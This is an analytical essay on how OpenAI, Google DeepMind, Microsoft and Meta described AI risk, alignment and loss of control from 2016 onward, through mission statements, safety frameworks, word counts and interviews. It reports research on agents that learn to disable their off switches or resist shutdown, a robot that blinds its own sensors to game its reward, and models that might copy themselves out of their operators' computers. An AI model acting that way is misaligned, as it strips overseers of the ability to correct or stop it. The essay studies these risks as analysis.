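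In this post, "alignment" meant both an unsolved problem about future machines and what made OpenAI's existing paid product follow instructions. OpenAI could therefore talk about alignment in 2022 without alarming people who only wanted a better chatbot.

ChatGPT came out that November. Three months later, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* acknowledged that some people in the field thought the risks of AGI were fictitious. OpenAI said it would be delighted if they were right, but "we are going to operate as if these risks are existential". OpenAI was describing how it would act under uncertainty, and it gave no probability. Later in the document, it wrote more definitely that a "misaligned superintelligent AGI could cause grievous harm to the world", and that an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence could do so too.

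Although OpenAI said it would operate as if the risks were existential, it still planned to release successively stronger systems. It argued that this would let society adapt and let the company learn from small mistakes, so that it never faced a problem it had one chance to get right. It promised to change course significantly if the dangers of release came to outweigh the benefits, and it listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among those dangers. The argument for early release works only if releasing systems does more to teach people how to manage AI than to make competitors hurry. If the main effect is to make competitors hurry, OpenAI was helping to bring about the race its charter had warned of. The post contains no evidence on which effect is larger. OpenAI also proposed some checks, including independent audits before new releases and an agreement among the most advanced projects to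 limit growth in the computing power they used.

In May 2023, six days after Altman testified to the Senate, OpenAI wrote of the "possibility of existential risk" in a post on governing superintelligence. It suggested an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and said leading developers might agree to limit how fast AI capabilities grew each year. In July, OpenAI warned in its Superalignment announcement that superintelligence "could lead to the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction", and said it thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade.

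Leike helped write both the July 2023 post and the one from August 2022. In both, he and his co-authors argued that human feedback would stop working once people could no longer judge what the systems did, and they proposed building an AI system that could do alignment research. The estimate of the stakes rose from "substantial risks" in 2022 to extinction in 2023, and the later post also included a four-year deadline and a budget.

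Part of the escalation comes from a change of subject. The 2022 post was about AGI, while the 2023 post was about superintelligence, a term OpenAI said in a footnote it had chosen to stress a much higher level of capability. A more capable machine could do more damage if it escaped control, so someone could have written both sentences without changing their beliefs. OpenAI may have turned to superintelligence in 2023 because it seemed closer, or because ChatGPT had given the company a much larger audience, including legislators and possible recruits.

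### Thresholds, then committees

OpenAI's submission to the British summit that autumn discussed both the misuse of "increasingly capable frontier models" and the problem of aligning superintelligence, which it assigned to separate teams. The team working on misuse wrote the Preparedness Framework of December 2023. Earlier posts had described a danger in a sentence, but the framework defined levels of danger, from low to critical, in four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and "model autonomy".

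Loss of control appears in the autonomy category. A model would reach the critical level if it could copy itself out of OpenAI's computers, survive and replicate elsewhere with minimal human instruction, or carry out AI research entirely by itself. OpenAI wrote that if a model escaped and survived, "controlling the model would be very difficult", and it might adapt to attempts to shut it down. A model that could do AI research alone might set off an "intelligence explosion", in which each improvement makes the next one easier.

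OpenAI promised not to release a model that still rated above medium after safety measures, and not to further develop one that still rated above high. Outsiders can hold a company to such rules more easily than to a statement that it takes existential risk seriously, though OpenAI would do the rating itself and called its thresholds speculative. Most of the framework concerned what people might do with a model, and even the autonomy category opens with "scaled misuse".

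In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team ten months into its four-year plan. The same month it formed a Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 states that the committee spent 90 days developing recommendations about how the company is run, covering independent governance, security, transparency, collaboration and a unified set of safety frameworks. The word "alignment" remained in the name of a new technique, deliberative alignment, which trains a model on the text of written safety rules. By the end of the year, at least in its account of the year's achievements, OpenAI was using the word mainly for a way of making current products behave.

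*How we think about safety and alignment*, which was online by April 2025, says that OpenAI used to see AGI as "a discontinuous moment" when its systems would suddenly become world-changing, and that it now sees the first AGI as one point in a series. This change of view can't by itself explain why OpenAI's language about extinction faded, because OpenAI had already called the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence" in February 2023, when it was still willing to "operate as if these risks are existential".

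OpenAI's warning about a race seems to have lasted longer than its warning about extinction. *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* (index.vn, 2026) reports that the company's April 2026 statement of principles mentions AGI twice, compared with 12 times in the charter, and reverses the charter's position on competing with other laboratories.

### The mission statement on the tax return

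OpenAI's nonprofit parent must file a tax return every year and describe its mission on it, so the same organisation has answered the same question annually since 2016. The programmer Simon Willison collected the answers. The tax authority can use them to judge whether a nonprofit still deserves its exemption, as Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, points out. The wording on safety and openness changed as follows:

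- For 2016 and 2017, OpenAI wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology" and to share its plans openly.
- For 2018, the year of the charter, it dropped the sentence about openness. It kept the phrase about safe AI, which is still there in the return that OpenAI filed for 2020.
- For 2021, it no longer offered to help the world build safe AI and instead aimed to "develop and responsibly deploy" it.
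- For 2022 and 2023, it wanted to build AI that "safely benefits humanity".
- For 2024, it cut the whole statement to one sentence: "OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity."

Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, drew attention to the last change in *Does AI serve society or shareholders*. He observed that "safely" had disappeared as OpenAI was turning from a nonprofit into a business increasingly focused on profit. Fortune then reported the story. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, wrote that every earlier filing had contained the word "safely". Her own list of the texts shows that only two did, though all of them mentioned safe AI in some form. She also lists six versions, which makes five changes rather than the six in her title.

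The tax years on the forms are also misleading. Altman signed the return for 2024 on 17 November 2025, under the nonprofit's new name, so the one-sentence mission dates from the restructuring and doesn't show how OpenAI described itself during 2024. In November 2024, six months after the Superalignment team ended, OpenAI still told the tax authority that it meant to build AI that "safely benefits humanity". If the return for 2022 followed the same timetable, OpenAI added "safely" in late 2023, the year it published its most alarming posts.

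The replacement sentence had been on OpenAI's website since 2018. It is the mission in the charter without the charter's definition of AGI. Elsewhere in the same return, OpenAI still wrote of AI that "safely benefits humanity", and Gioino quotes the company's explanation that its words had changed "to serve the same goal". The deletion is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI's leaders had stopped worrying about safety.

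Ebrahim has a better argument, which doesn't depend on what the leaders believe. He wrote that if neither the foundation nor the company includes safety in its mission, it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for safety. The charter does promise to attempt to build safe AGI, but in a separate sentence that is not on the form.

Another deleted phrase, which described OpenAI as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", may matter more. It appeared in every version up to 2023. In February 2023, OpenAI described the cap on its investors' returns as a protection because it removed the incentive to release something "potentially catastrophically dangerous" for profit. Gioino reports that the $6.6 billion OpenAI raised in late 2024 would have turned into debt unless OpenAI became a company in which investors could own shares with no cap on returns.

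### Counting the words

Quoting one sentence from each text has an obvious weakness, which is that the choice of sentence can make the trend. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, avoided this by counting. They collected 424 articles from the news and research sections of OpenAI's site, published between December 2015 and July 2025, and tracked 75 concepts in them. Each concept gathers the variants of a word, so that "safe", "safely" and "safety" count as one. They printed yearly figures for nine of the concepts. These are four of them, for the years around ChatGPT:

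| Concept | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe or safety | 24 | 64 | 384 | 687 |
| Risk | 12 | 45 | 203 | 386 |
| Alignment | 4 | 57 | 37 | 40 |
| Governance | 0 | 0 | 33 | 18 |

Mentions of safety grew about 29-fold in three years and mentions of risk 32-fold, and both rose most steeply in 2023. Wilfley and colleagues did not divide these counts by the amount OpenAI published, so some of the growth may only reflect more posts.

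Comparing two words within the same year controls for how much OpenAI published, because both come from the same body of text. In 2022 OpenAI used "alignment" almost as often as "safety". By 2024 it used "safety" 17 times for each use of "alignment". Throughout the period, it mentioned risk 50% to 70% as often as safety. The broad terms "safety" and "risk" therefore grew together, while "alignment", the technical term for the control problem, fell far behind.

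Mentions of "alignment" also rose a year before mentions of "governance", but a single article probably accounts for most of the 57 mentions of "alignment" in 2022. Leike, Schulman and Wu used the word about 40 times in their August post that year. The table is therefore only limited evidence that OpenAI's researchers were writing about the technical problem before the company began asking for institutions to manage it, and before ChatGPT had made AI an urgent matter for legislators. That order of events would count against the idea that OpenAI took up the subject in order to lobby.

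The governance figures are ambiguous in another way. OpenAI's posts of February, May and July 2023 used the word only about five times in total, so most of the 33 mentions that year came from other articles. Some of those mentions may refer to the governance of OpenAI itself, whose board dismissed Altman that November and then reinstated him.

The study's counts of other terms can also mislead. "Policy" peaked at 143 mentions in 2017, long before OpenAI said much about regulation, because in reinforcement learning a policy is the rule by which a program chooses its actions. "Safe" reached 121 in 2019 and fell to 27 the next year. Wilfley and colleagues connect the 2019 figure with Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments that OpenAI released for testing whether programs could learn without breaking safety constraints. The measured growth in mentions of safety therefore depends heavily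 on the starting year. From 2019 to 2024, it was less than sixfold.

In the later years OpenAI used "safety" for several subjects, including rules about what ChatGPT may write and the protection of children, which had its own post in April 2024. The word also appears in the name of the Safety and Security Committee. Between 2023 and 2024 the number of news articles that OpenAI labelled "Safety" fell from 13 to 10, while mentions of the word rose by 79%. Either the articles became longer or the word spread into posts on other subjects. The labels aren't stable, since OpenAI moved "Planning for AGI and beyond" from "Safety & Alignment" to "Safety".

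The launch post on OpenAI's site has changed. Wilfley and colleagues found no mention of safety in 2015, which is correct for the current version of the post, but Conn's copy contains one.

The nine concepts with yearly figures do not include loss of control or extinction. An article warning that superintelligence might kill everyone and an article about a new content filter both raise the total for "safe". In the seven main texts from the launch post to the Superalignment announcement, OpenAI wrote "extinction" once and "existential" three times, all in 2023. Reporters noticed these words despite their rarity, because such a warning from the maker of ChatGPT is more newsworthy than another mention of safety.

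### Safety and ethics

Wilfley and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from their counts, arguing that OpenAI's web articles "displace ethics discourse in favour of safety". They say the company recast ethics in the language of safety and alignment, which suits engineers and investors, and that this pushed aside questions about justice and the people AI affects. They call this ethics-washing, which means using moral language to protect a company's reputation without accepting any constraint.

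The word "ethics" did not appear in OpenAI's articles from 2015 to 2018, so the vocabulary of safety could not have displaced an earlier vocabulary of ethics on the company's site. The yearly count for "ethics" never exceeded seven and peaked in 2024, as did the count for "safety". The launch post and the charter do not use the word. Only 16 of the 424 articles do, and the one that uses it most announced a new compliance officer whose previous job title at Uber included it.

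The yearly counts for "ethics" add up to 16, the same as the number of articles, yet the researchers also report that five of those articles use the term two or three times. The row may therefore count articles instead of mentions, or leave out variants such as "ethical". Correcting the row would add at most ten mentions.

OpenAI's research publications offer slightly more support for displacement. Wilfley and colleagues checked 180 of them and found some form of the word in 31 (17%), compared with 4% of the web articles. The three that used it most date from 2018, 2019 and 2020, which might point to a later decline. But OpenAI wrote two of those three with outside partners, and Wilfley and colleagues suggest that such partners encouraged the ethical vocabulary. Papers are also usually longer than blog posts, so any given word is more likely to appear in them.

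The researchers have better evidence for absorption. They converted recurring phrases into lists of numbers that represent their meanings, grouped the phrases whose numbers were close, and labelled the groups by hand. In the research publications, law and regulation formed a separate group. In the web articles, topics such as security, transparency and governance were grouped together around safety. OpenAI's labels are also consistent with absorption, since only seven of the 52 research articles it filed under "Ethics & Safety" mention ethics in the text.

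Still, a company can discuss ethical problems without using the word. In the GPT-2 post, OpenAI worried about "deceptive, biased, or abusive language", and in the Superalignment post it listed bias, discrimination and economic disruption among the problems that other teams were working on. To find out whether talk of extreme risk crowded out talk of present harms, someone would need to measure what share of everything OpenAI published each year dealt with these problems, and what share dealt with superintelligence and extinction.

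The most direct evidence that OpenAI ranked the risks of superintelligence above those of existing systems is in its May 2023 post. OpenAI judged the risks of existing systems to be "commensurate with other Internet technologies" and thought society's likely ways of handling them were appropriate. It warned that applying similar standards to today's AI and to superintelligence might "water down the focus" on the more powerful systems.

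## Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta in public

In June 2016, two parts of Google each published research on AI systems that cause unintended harm, seven years before OpenAI wrote about extinction on its website. DeepMind's "Safely Interruptible Agents" studied how a machine might learn to stop people from switching it off. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", from Google's own researchers, used the example of a cleaning robot that breaks a vase. For years afterwards, DeepMind discussed machines that escape human correction, while Google mostly discussed making its products well.

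### The red button and the vase

DeepMind's paper came first. Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studied programs that learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The abstract, which appears in MIRI's *New paper* (2016), describes a human operator who must sometimes "press the big red button" to stop a harmful series of actions. If each press reduces the program's reward, the program may learn to keep the operator away from the button. Orseau and Armstrong proved that some common learning methods never learn to do this, and that a small change would prevent it in others. eWeek's *Google Researchers Explore Ways to Ensure Safety of Future AI Systems* called the project "a kill switch for rogue AI systems".

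Three weeks after MIRI announced that paper, Google introduced "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" on its research blog in a different tone. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) wrote that most earlier discussion of the risks had been "very hypothetical and speculative" and that researchers should ground it in real machine learning. He listed five problems and called them "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems".

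*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sorted accidents by where the design had gone wrong. A designer may give a cleaning robot the wrong goal. If the goal is only to clean quickly, the robot may knock over a vase in its way, and if its reward depends on seeing no mess, it may disable its own vision. In other cases the goal is right but takes too much effort to check each time. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep phones, but it can't ask about every object on the floor. The learning process can also cause accidents, as when a robot experiments by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket, or applies habits it learned in an office to a factory.

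The vase is hard to protect. The designer could penalise the robot for breaking it, but a room holds too many breakable things to list. Penalising any change to the room would cover them all, but the robot would then work against the people around it by resisting changes they make, since those would count against it too. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing isn't safe when the robot is holding a heavy box.

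Amodei and colleagues knew their subject was close to Bostrom's. They wrote that public discussion had dwelt on extreme scenarios involving superintelligence, but they thought a useful discussion of accidents did not need these scenarios and that invoking them was likely to make it vague. They also warned that machines in direct control of things such as industrial processes could cause harm "in a way that humans cannot necessarily correct or oversee". Olah left this warning, which is nearly a definition of loss of control, out of the blog post.

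An advantage of the engineering approach was that researchers could test whether a robot breaks vases, while nobody in 2016 could test Bostrom's argument. The approach also let Google present safety to the public as careful workmanship. The mild wording is poor evidence of what the researchers privately feared. Lovely reports that in October 2023 Amodei, one of those researchers, put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10% to 25%.

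DeepMind discussed the off switch on its own website in November 2017. *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* (Leike, Krakovna and Orseau, 2017) described nine tests set on small grids. The program collects reward, while the researchers keep a second score, hidden from the program, for whether it reached its goal safely. In the test of the "shutdown problem", the program has to reach a green square. The short route crosses a pink square that halts the program half the time. A longer route crosses a purple button that disables the pink square.

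The researchers tested two of the best learning programs of the day. A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow ignored it and went straight for the goal. A2C values a route by the reward it actually collected, including any loss from interruptions, so it learned to press the button that prevents them. Rainbow values each move as though the best possible moves will follow, and interruptions distort that estimate much less. Rainbow was no safer in general, since both programs pushed a box into a corner where they could not retrieve it in another test, and both performed badly when the researchers moved a patch of lava after training.

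Leike and colleagues called these results unsurprising, since nobody had designed the programs to pass the tests. Still, A2C disabled its off switch because the longer route earned more reward, without any wish to survive or any idea of what a switch is. The results did not show whether a far more capable system would do the same in the real world, and the researchers did not estimate the size of the danger. Leike later moved to OpenAI, where he co-wrote its 2022 and 2023 posts on alignment.

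In September 2018, DeepMind's safety researchers wrote on a separate blog that their field had three parts: specifying the right goal, making systems robust, and staying able to monitor and interrupt them while they run. By then, interruption had become a standard topic at DeepMind.

### How the parent company put it

Sergey Brin, then president of Alphabet, discussed AI risks in the company's *2017 Founders' Letter* to shareholders, published in April 2018. He asked how AI would affect jobs, whether it was fair and how it might manipulate people. He wrote that safety concerns ranged from "the fears of sci-fi style sentience" to the testing of self-driving cars, and that serious research was going into all these issues.

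Brin was more open about long-term questions than Google had been in its 2016 submission to the White House, which set them aside. But "sentience" was a misleading name for the problem his own laboratory was studying, because A2C had disabled its switch without being conscious. A shareholder who read only the letter would have thought the long-term concern was about machines becoming conscious.

Two months later, Google published a set of AI principles after its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. The company had agreed not to renew the contract, according to Digital Trends. Google promised not to build weapons, or surveillance that violated international norms. It also promised to "avoid unintended results that create risks of harm", to test some systems in constrained environments, and to keep its AI under "appropriate human direction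 and control". That last promise appears with others about feedback and appeals under the heading "Be accountable to people", and has more to do with the rights of people affected by AI than with containing a machine.

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, called Google's AI principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". In February 2025 the company dropped the pledges on weapons and surveillance. Google could withdraw such promises whenever it liked, so the principles were a weaker commitment than Pichai's description suggested.

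Google's longest discussion of controlling AI was in a 2019 white paper for policymakers, *Perspectives on Issues in AI Governance*. The paper reused the example of the cleaning robot, which this time hides dirt under the carpet, and added a robot barista that finds the fastest way to deliver coffee is to throw the cup. It also described eight safeguards on an AI system that runs the cooling in Google's data centres, including a human override that is always available.

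The white paper also covers switching AI off. Google thought consumers should always be able to avoid dealing with an AI system. It recommended that businesses have a clear approval process for turning a system off, because other people might depend on it, and turning off a program that monitors for accidents could cause one. Needing permission is a real obstacle to stopping a system. DeepMind's researchers had asked about another, whether a machine would let people switch it off, and only that one involves a system acting against its makers.

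Google was more sceptical of human supervision than most companies. It said that the belief that a person in the loop provides a fail-safe is, in many instances, "a fallacy". Nobody can check every recommendation, so people review the cases where the system has low confidence and miss the errors it makes with high confidence. People who have worked for a long time with a reliable system also stop questioning it. This is a serious argument about how people lose control of machines in ordinary use, even without superintelligence.

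In the white paper, Google suggested looking at earlier technologies that had raised ethical "(and at the extreme, existential)" questions, such as nuclear power and genetic engineering. In the same passage, it praised the 2017 Asilomar AI principles as an example of self-restraint by researchers, but did not mention that one of them calls for planning against catastrophic and existential risks from AI.

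Near the end, Google wrote that some uses of AI could bring "a major and irrevocable shift in the scale of possible harm", and that letting companies set the rules for these uses would be undemocratic. Its examples were a new kind of weapon and the loss of anonymity in a crowd. Either would require people to choose to deploy the technology. Google expected existing regulators and self-regulation to be enough for nearly everything else.

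The parent company's plainest statement came in an April 2023 interview for *60 Minutes*, which Lovely found in a paywalled extra to the programme. When Scott Pelley of CBS asked about the downsides of AI, Pichai answered that at some point "humanity loses control of the technology it's developing". Pelley's voice-over immediately said that this meant control over disinformation and fake images. The edit makes it impossible to tell whether Pichai meant something larger.

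### From extreme risks to severe harm

On 25 May 2023 the newly merged Google DeepMind announced a paper with much stronger language. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) defined extreme risks partly by the scale of harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also included severe disruption of society, such as a war between states or the "widespread disempowerment of publics, governments, and other human-led organisations". Ten of the 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind. The others included two people from OpenAI and Jack Clark, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic.

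"Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposed that developers test separately whether a model could cause extreme harm and whether it would. It listed nine dangerous abilities to test for, including deception, cyberattack and "self-proliferation". A model capable of self-proliferation might break out of its computer system, earn money through ransomware or odd jobs online, and rent computers to run more AI systems. The tests of a model's tendencies again involved the off switch, with one checking whether a model resists shutdown. The paper recommended that developers treat any model with abilities sufficient for extreme harm as highly dangerous, on the assumption that someone would misuse it or that its training had gone wrong.

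Some of the advice would cost a company money. Shevlane and colleagues wrote that alarming results should delay or pause training, and that developers should avoid firm promises to customers and investors about launch dates. They also wrote that under a mature regulatory system, an outside auditor or regulator might have to approve a risky training run. These were researchers' recommendations, and Google had not committed to following them.

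As in 2016, the company's post was gentler than the paper. *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (Shevlane, 2023) kept the phrase "extreme risks" and the warning that badly aligned models might do harm "even without anybody intending this", but it gave no death toll and did not mention the disempowerment of governments.

A year later the laboratory turned part of this work into company procedure. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) promised to watch for "Critical Capability Levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to contribute to severe harm. They set these levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. In *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*, Albergotti (2024) reported that the company would repeat its tests whenever the computing power behind a model grew sixfold, or after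 three months of further training. Early-warning tests were meant to catch a model before it could cross a threshold between rounds of testing.

One threshold for autonomy, quoted in the critical essay *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, is a model that can acquire resources and use them to run and sustain more copies of itself on rented hardware. This is close to what the 2023 paper called self-proliferation. But Dragan and colleagues wrote that their main goal on autonomy, as on biology and hacking, was to assess what "threat actors" could do with a model, so even self-copying had become mostly a problem of misuse. Loss of control is easier to find in the fourth field, where they feared "rapid and unmanageable escalation of AI capabilities".

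Google DeepMind considered all these risks "beyond the reach of present-day models". If a later model reached a threshold, the company would apply a plan that weighed the overall benefits and risks. Five months earlier, OpenAI had promised not to release any model that still rated above a set level of danger. The critic's title is fair on this point, because readers could not tell from the announcement what Google DeepMind had ruled out.

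By the end of 2024, Google had only partly adopted DeepMind's language about AI risk. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* ties its procedure to Google's AI Principles, and because the laboratory builds Google's leading models, its rules are in practice the company's rules. The wording softened from "extreme risks" in 2023 to "severe harm" in 2024, and *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) and *Frontier Safety Framework 3.1* both keep "severe harm". But according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's new AI safety guidelines*, the company later warned of "catastrophic" consequences if threat actors had unrestricted access to AI that could improve itself.

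In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended the framework to models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, change or stop them. This came nine years after a research paper discussed a "red button" for stopping AI systems.

Much of this difference in tone probably arose because DeepMind's researchers wrote for other researchers, while Google's executives addressed customers, shareholders and officials. From 2016, Google had in-house material about runaway machines that it could have used to sell products or shape laws, but it left that material with the researchers.

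### Microsoft and the emergency brake

In 2016, Microsoft's Eric Horvitz told the Senate about fears of systems that modify themselves. The company's next big public statement, *The Future Computed* (2018), had little about such fears in its opening. In the foreword, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its head of AI research, Harry Shum, imagined life in 2038, when Cortana, the company's digital assistant, would order a sister's birthday flowers and answer routine email without help.

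Smith and Shum described dangers from people and markets. They expected criminals to exploit AI as they had exploited the post and the telegraph, and they worried about jobs. To show that a technology's effects on work are hard to foresee, they used the example of the car, which reduced the number of horses and therefore the demand for hay. Farmers switched to other crops, prices fell and rural banks suffered. Smith and Shum listed six principles for AI, including that it should be "reliable and safe" and "accountable", but did not repeat Microsoft's 2016 explanation that accountability should let people undo harm.

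Smith and Shum wanted laws on AI, and called the view that it needed no help from regulators "unrealistic and even misguided". But they wanted agreement on principles first, then best practices, then rules, and thought this would take more than a couple of years but less than two decades.

Microsoft took five years to propose rules about control. On 25 May 2023, the day Google DeepMind announced its paper on extreme risks, Microsoft published *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, in which Smith wrote that companies and governments had to make keeping AI under human control a priority. Microsoft also backed Altman's call for a dedicated agency that week (Fortune, *Top A.I. companies are getting serious about A.I. safety*, 2023).

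The most specific proposal was for emergency brakes on AI that runs critical infrastructure, such as an electricity grid, a water system or city traffic. Governments would decide which systems were risky enough to need them, and the law would require operators to build in the brakes and test them regularly. The systems would run only in licensed data centres, where a second brake would be available if the first failed. Smith compared these to the brakes that engineers have long built into lifts, school buses and high-speed trains.

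A brake is useful whether the trouble comes from a fault, an attack or a system that pursues the wrong goal, so Microsoft could ask for one without taking a position on superintelligence. The second brake, in the data centre, is a sensible precaution against the behaviour DeepMind had found in 2017, since a program that learns to disable its own switch may not be able to reach one there. Neither brake would help against a model that had already copied itself elsewhere. Google's worry of 2019 also applies to a power grid, because an operator who stops the AI needs another way to keep electricity flowing.

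Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, emphasised different things in two 2023 interviews that Lovely records. In February, CBS asked him about AI going wrong in a way that ended humanity. Nadella replied that runaway AI, "if it happens, it's a real problem", and that the answer was to start with uses where people were unquestionably in charge. In June, weeks after the blueprint, WIRED asked him about superintelligence, and he said he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". He explained that the industrial revolution had come very late to the places where he grew up, and that he wanted everyone to share in the next one. The two answers are compatible if Nadella trusted human control of AI, but he acknowledged only in the first that it might fail.

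### Meta's case against alarm

Mark Zuckerberg hardly changed his position for eight years. In the 2016 interview where he called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical", he compared it to someone in the 1800s worrying that planes might crash. He said people built planes first and made them safe afterwards, and that if they had put safety first "no one would ever have built a plane". In July 2017, in a live broadcast from his garden, he said he did not understand people who drummed up doomsday scenarios, and called this pretty irresponsible. Elon Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited.

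Zuckerberg called warnings of AI catastrophe irresponsible because he thought AI would prevent car crashes and help doctors diagnose disease, so anyone who delayed it would share responsibility for deaths it could have prevented. On this view, those deaths were certain and numerous, while the catastrophe was hypothetical. By April 2024 he had narrowed his claim, saying only that nothing he or others in the field were working on "in the next year" was in the ballpark of existential risk.

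Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI research from 2013 and later became Meta's chief AI scientist, made the technical case. In *Scientific American* in 2019, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people seek power over one another because they evolved as social animals that competed for it. They said that intelligence alone does not create that drive and that a machine would have it only if someone built it in.

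Stuart Russell objected in an online debate that year with a version of Bostrom's argument. He said that a robot told only to fetch coffee would have a reason to resist being switched off, even without a drive for power, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. DeepMind's A2C program had already done something similar on its chessboard. LeCun answered that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine one open-ended goal and no safeguards, and that people would correct bad goals as they noticed them, much as they amend bad laws.

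LeCun also doubted that language models could become dangerous in this way. These models write one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of sending the answer off course for good, an answer of *n* tokens has a (1 − *e*)ⁿ chance of staying on course. With an error rate of 1%, a 500-token answer has less than a 1% chance of staying right to the end. He concluded that these models were a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence. His calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. Models that check and revise their own reasoning, such as OpenAI's o1 of September 2024, violate the second assumption, and this part of his argument has held up least well.

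In 2022 LeCun described his preferred design, a system that would use an internal model of the world to predict the results of its possible actions. It would then choose the actions that best met its goals within built-in limits it could not alter, so safety would be part of every choice. But people would still have to write those limits, and Amodei and colleagues had shown how hard that is even for a robot that must avoid breaking vases in a room. LeCun expected engineers to refine the limits through experience, just as experience had helped them make jet engines reliable. Both sides accept that engineers learn from failure, but they disagree about whether anyone could still correct a very capable system after its first serious failure.

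In a July 2024 letter titled "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", Zuckerberg argued for releasing models freely. He distinguished between unintentional and intentional harm. Unintentional harm ranged from bad health advice to models that copy themselves or pursue a goal at humanity's expense, a fear he attributed to others and associated with science fiction. He argued that open models should be safer against unintentional harm because many more people can inspect and test them.

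On deliberate harm, he argued that large institutions could keep small criminals in check by running the same models on far more computers. He saw hostile states as a different problem, but thought they would steal closed models anyway, since a model fits on a small drive. In his view, secrecy would therefore mostly hold back universities, start-ups and friendly countries.

Meta's argument for openness is stronger than a flat denial of danger. If AI becomes dangerous gradually, through systems that many people can examine, openness makes it more likely that someone finds a flaw while it is still small. Secrecy would leave a few companies to judge how dangerous their products are and decide who else may build them, and those companies have a financial interest in both decisions. To rebut this, an opponent has to show that the danger could arrive suddenly, or that some attacks would succeed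 even against defenders with better computers.

The second of these is easier to show. Someone who releases a pathogen needs to succeed only once, and more computing power does not make anyone immune. Meta also can't recall a model after people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards with further training. Zuckerberg's comparison with aviation has a related weakness, because investigators survive a plane crash but might not survive a catastrophe caused by AI.

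Meta had interests of its own. Zuckerberg pointed out in the letter that the company did not rely on selling access to AI models for its income, so giving them away cost it less than it would have cost OpenAI. But he had dismissed the danger in 2016, seven years before Meta released its first Llama model, so his view can't have come from a wish to defend open models. An older concern about lawmakers may have played a part. Lovely quotes Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* on a dinner at which Zuckerberg, LeCun and colleagues tried to talk Musk out of his fears. They told him that DeepMind's systems could only score points in video games and that people could shut one down as easily as a car. According to Metz, Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm.

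Meta later qualified its view that openness was the safe choice. In February 2025 it published a safety framework that provided for withholding models that could enable catastrophic cyberattacks or biological and chemical attacks. That July Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. He had not adopted OpenAI's language about extinction.

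Leaders of other large firms shared his earlier tone. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, said in 2018 that the idea of an AI overlord that "subjugates us or kills us all" was overhyped. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that most of these systems run on, told *The New Yorker* in 2023 that the AI behind a robot was "no different than how microwaves work".

### First official uses

Google, DeepMind and Microsoft first used this language in writing for researchers or legislators, years before they used it with a wider public. The table covers the companies' best-known documents and leaves out interviews and joint statements. A more obscure paper could move some of the dates earlier.

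| Company | Language | First official use | Type of document |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Loss of control: a machine that learns to avoid interruption | June 2016 | Research paper |
| Google | Loss of control: harm that people may be unable to correct | June 2016 | Research paper |
| Google DeepMind | Catastrophic risk: tens of thousands of deaths | May 2023 | Research paper with outside co-authors |
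| Microsoft | Loss of control: fears of systems that modify themselves | November 2016 | Testimony to the Senate |
| Microsoft | Loss of control: emergency brakes on AI in infrastructure | May 2023 | Policy blueprint |
| Meta | Loss of control: a fear attributed to others | July 2024 | Open letter from the chief executive |
| Meta | Catastrophic risk: cyber, biological and chemical attacks | February 2025 | Safety framework |

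## What public companies told investors about AI risk

Microsoft first warned shareholders about AI in detail in August 2018, and Alphabet followed in February 2019. By then DeepMind had published research on programs that disable their off switches, and Microsoft had told the Senate about fears of systems that modify themselves. Both companies left these dangers out of their annual reports and instead warned shareholders about faulty products, bad publicity and lawsuits.

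### How lawyers write a risk factor

A company must tell shareholders about a risk that is material. The US Supreme Court held in 1976 that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. In 1988 it added that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both how likely the event is and how large its effects would be. This test is hard to apply to human extinction. Even a small probability should count, because extinction would ruin every shareholder, but between 2016 and 2024 experts did not agree on any probability. A company's lawyers could therefore leave the risk out in good faith, though this would have been harder to justify if the chief executive had told them that he put the chance at 10%.

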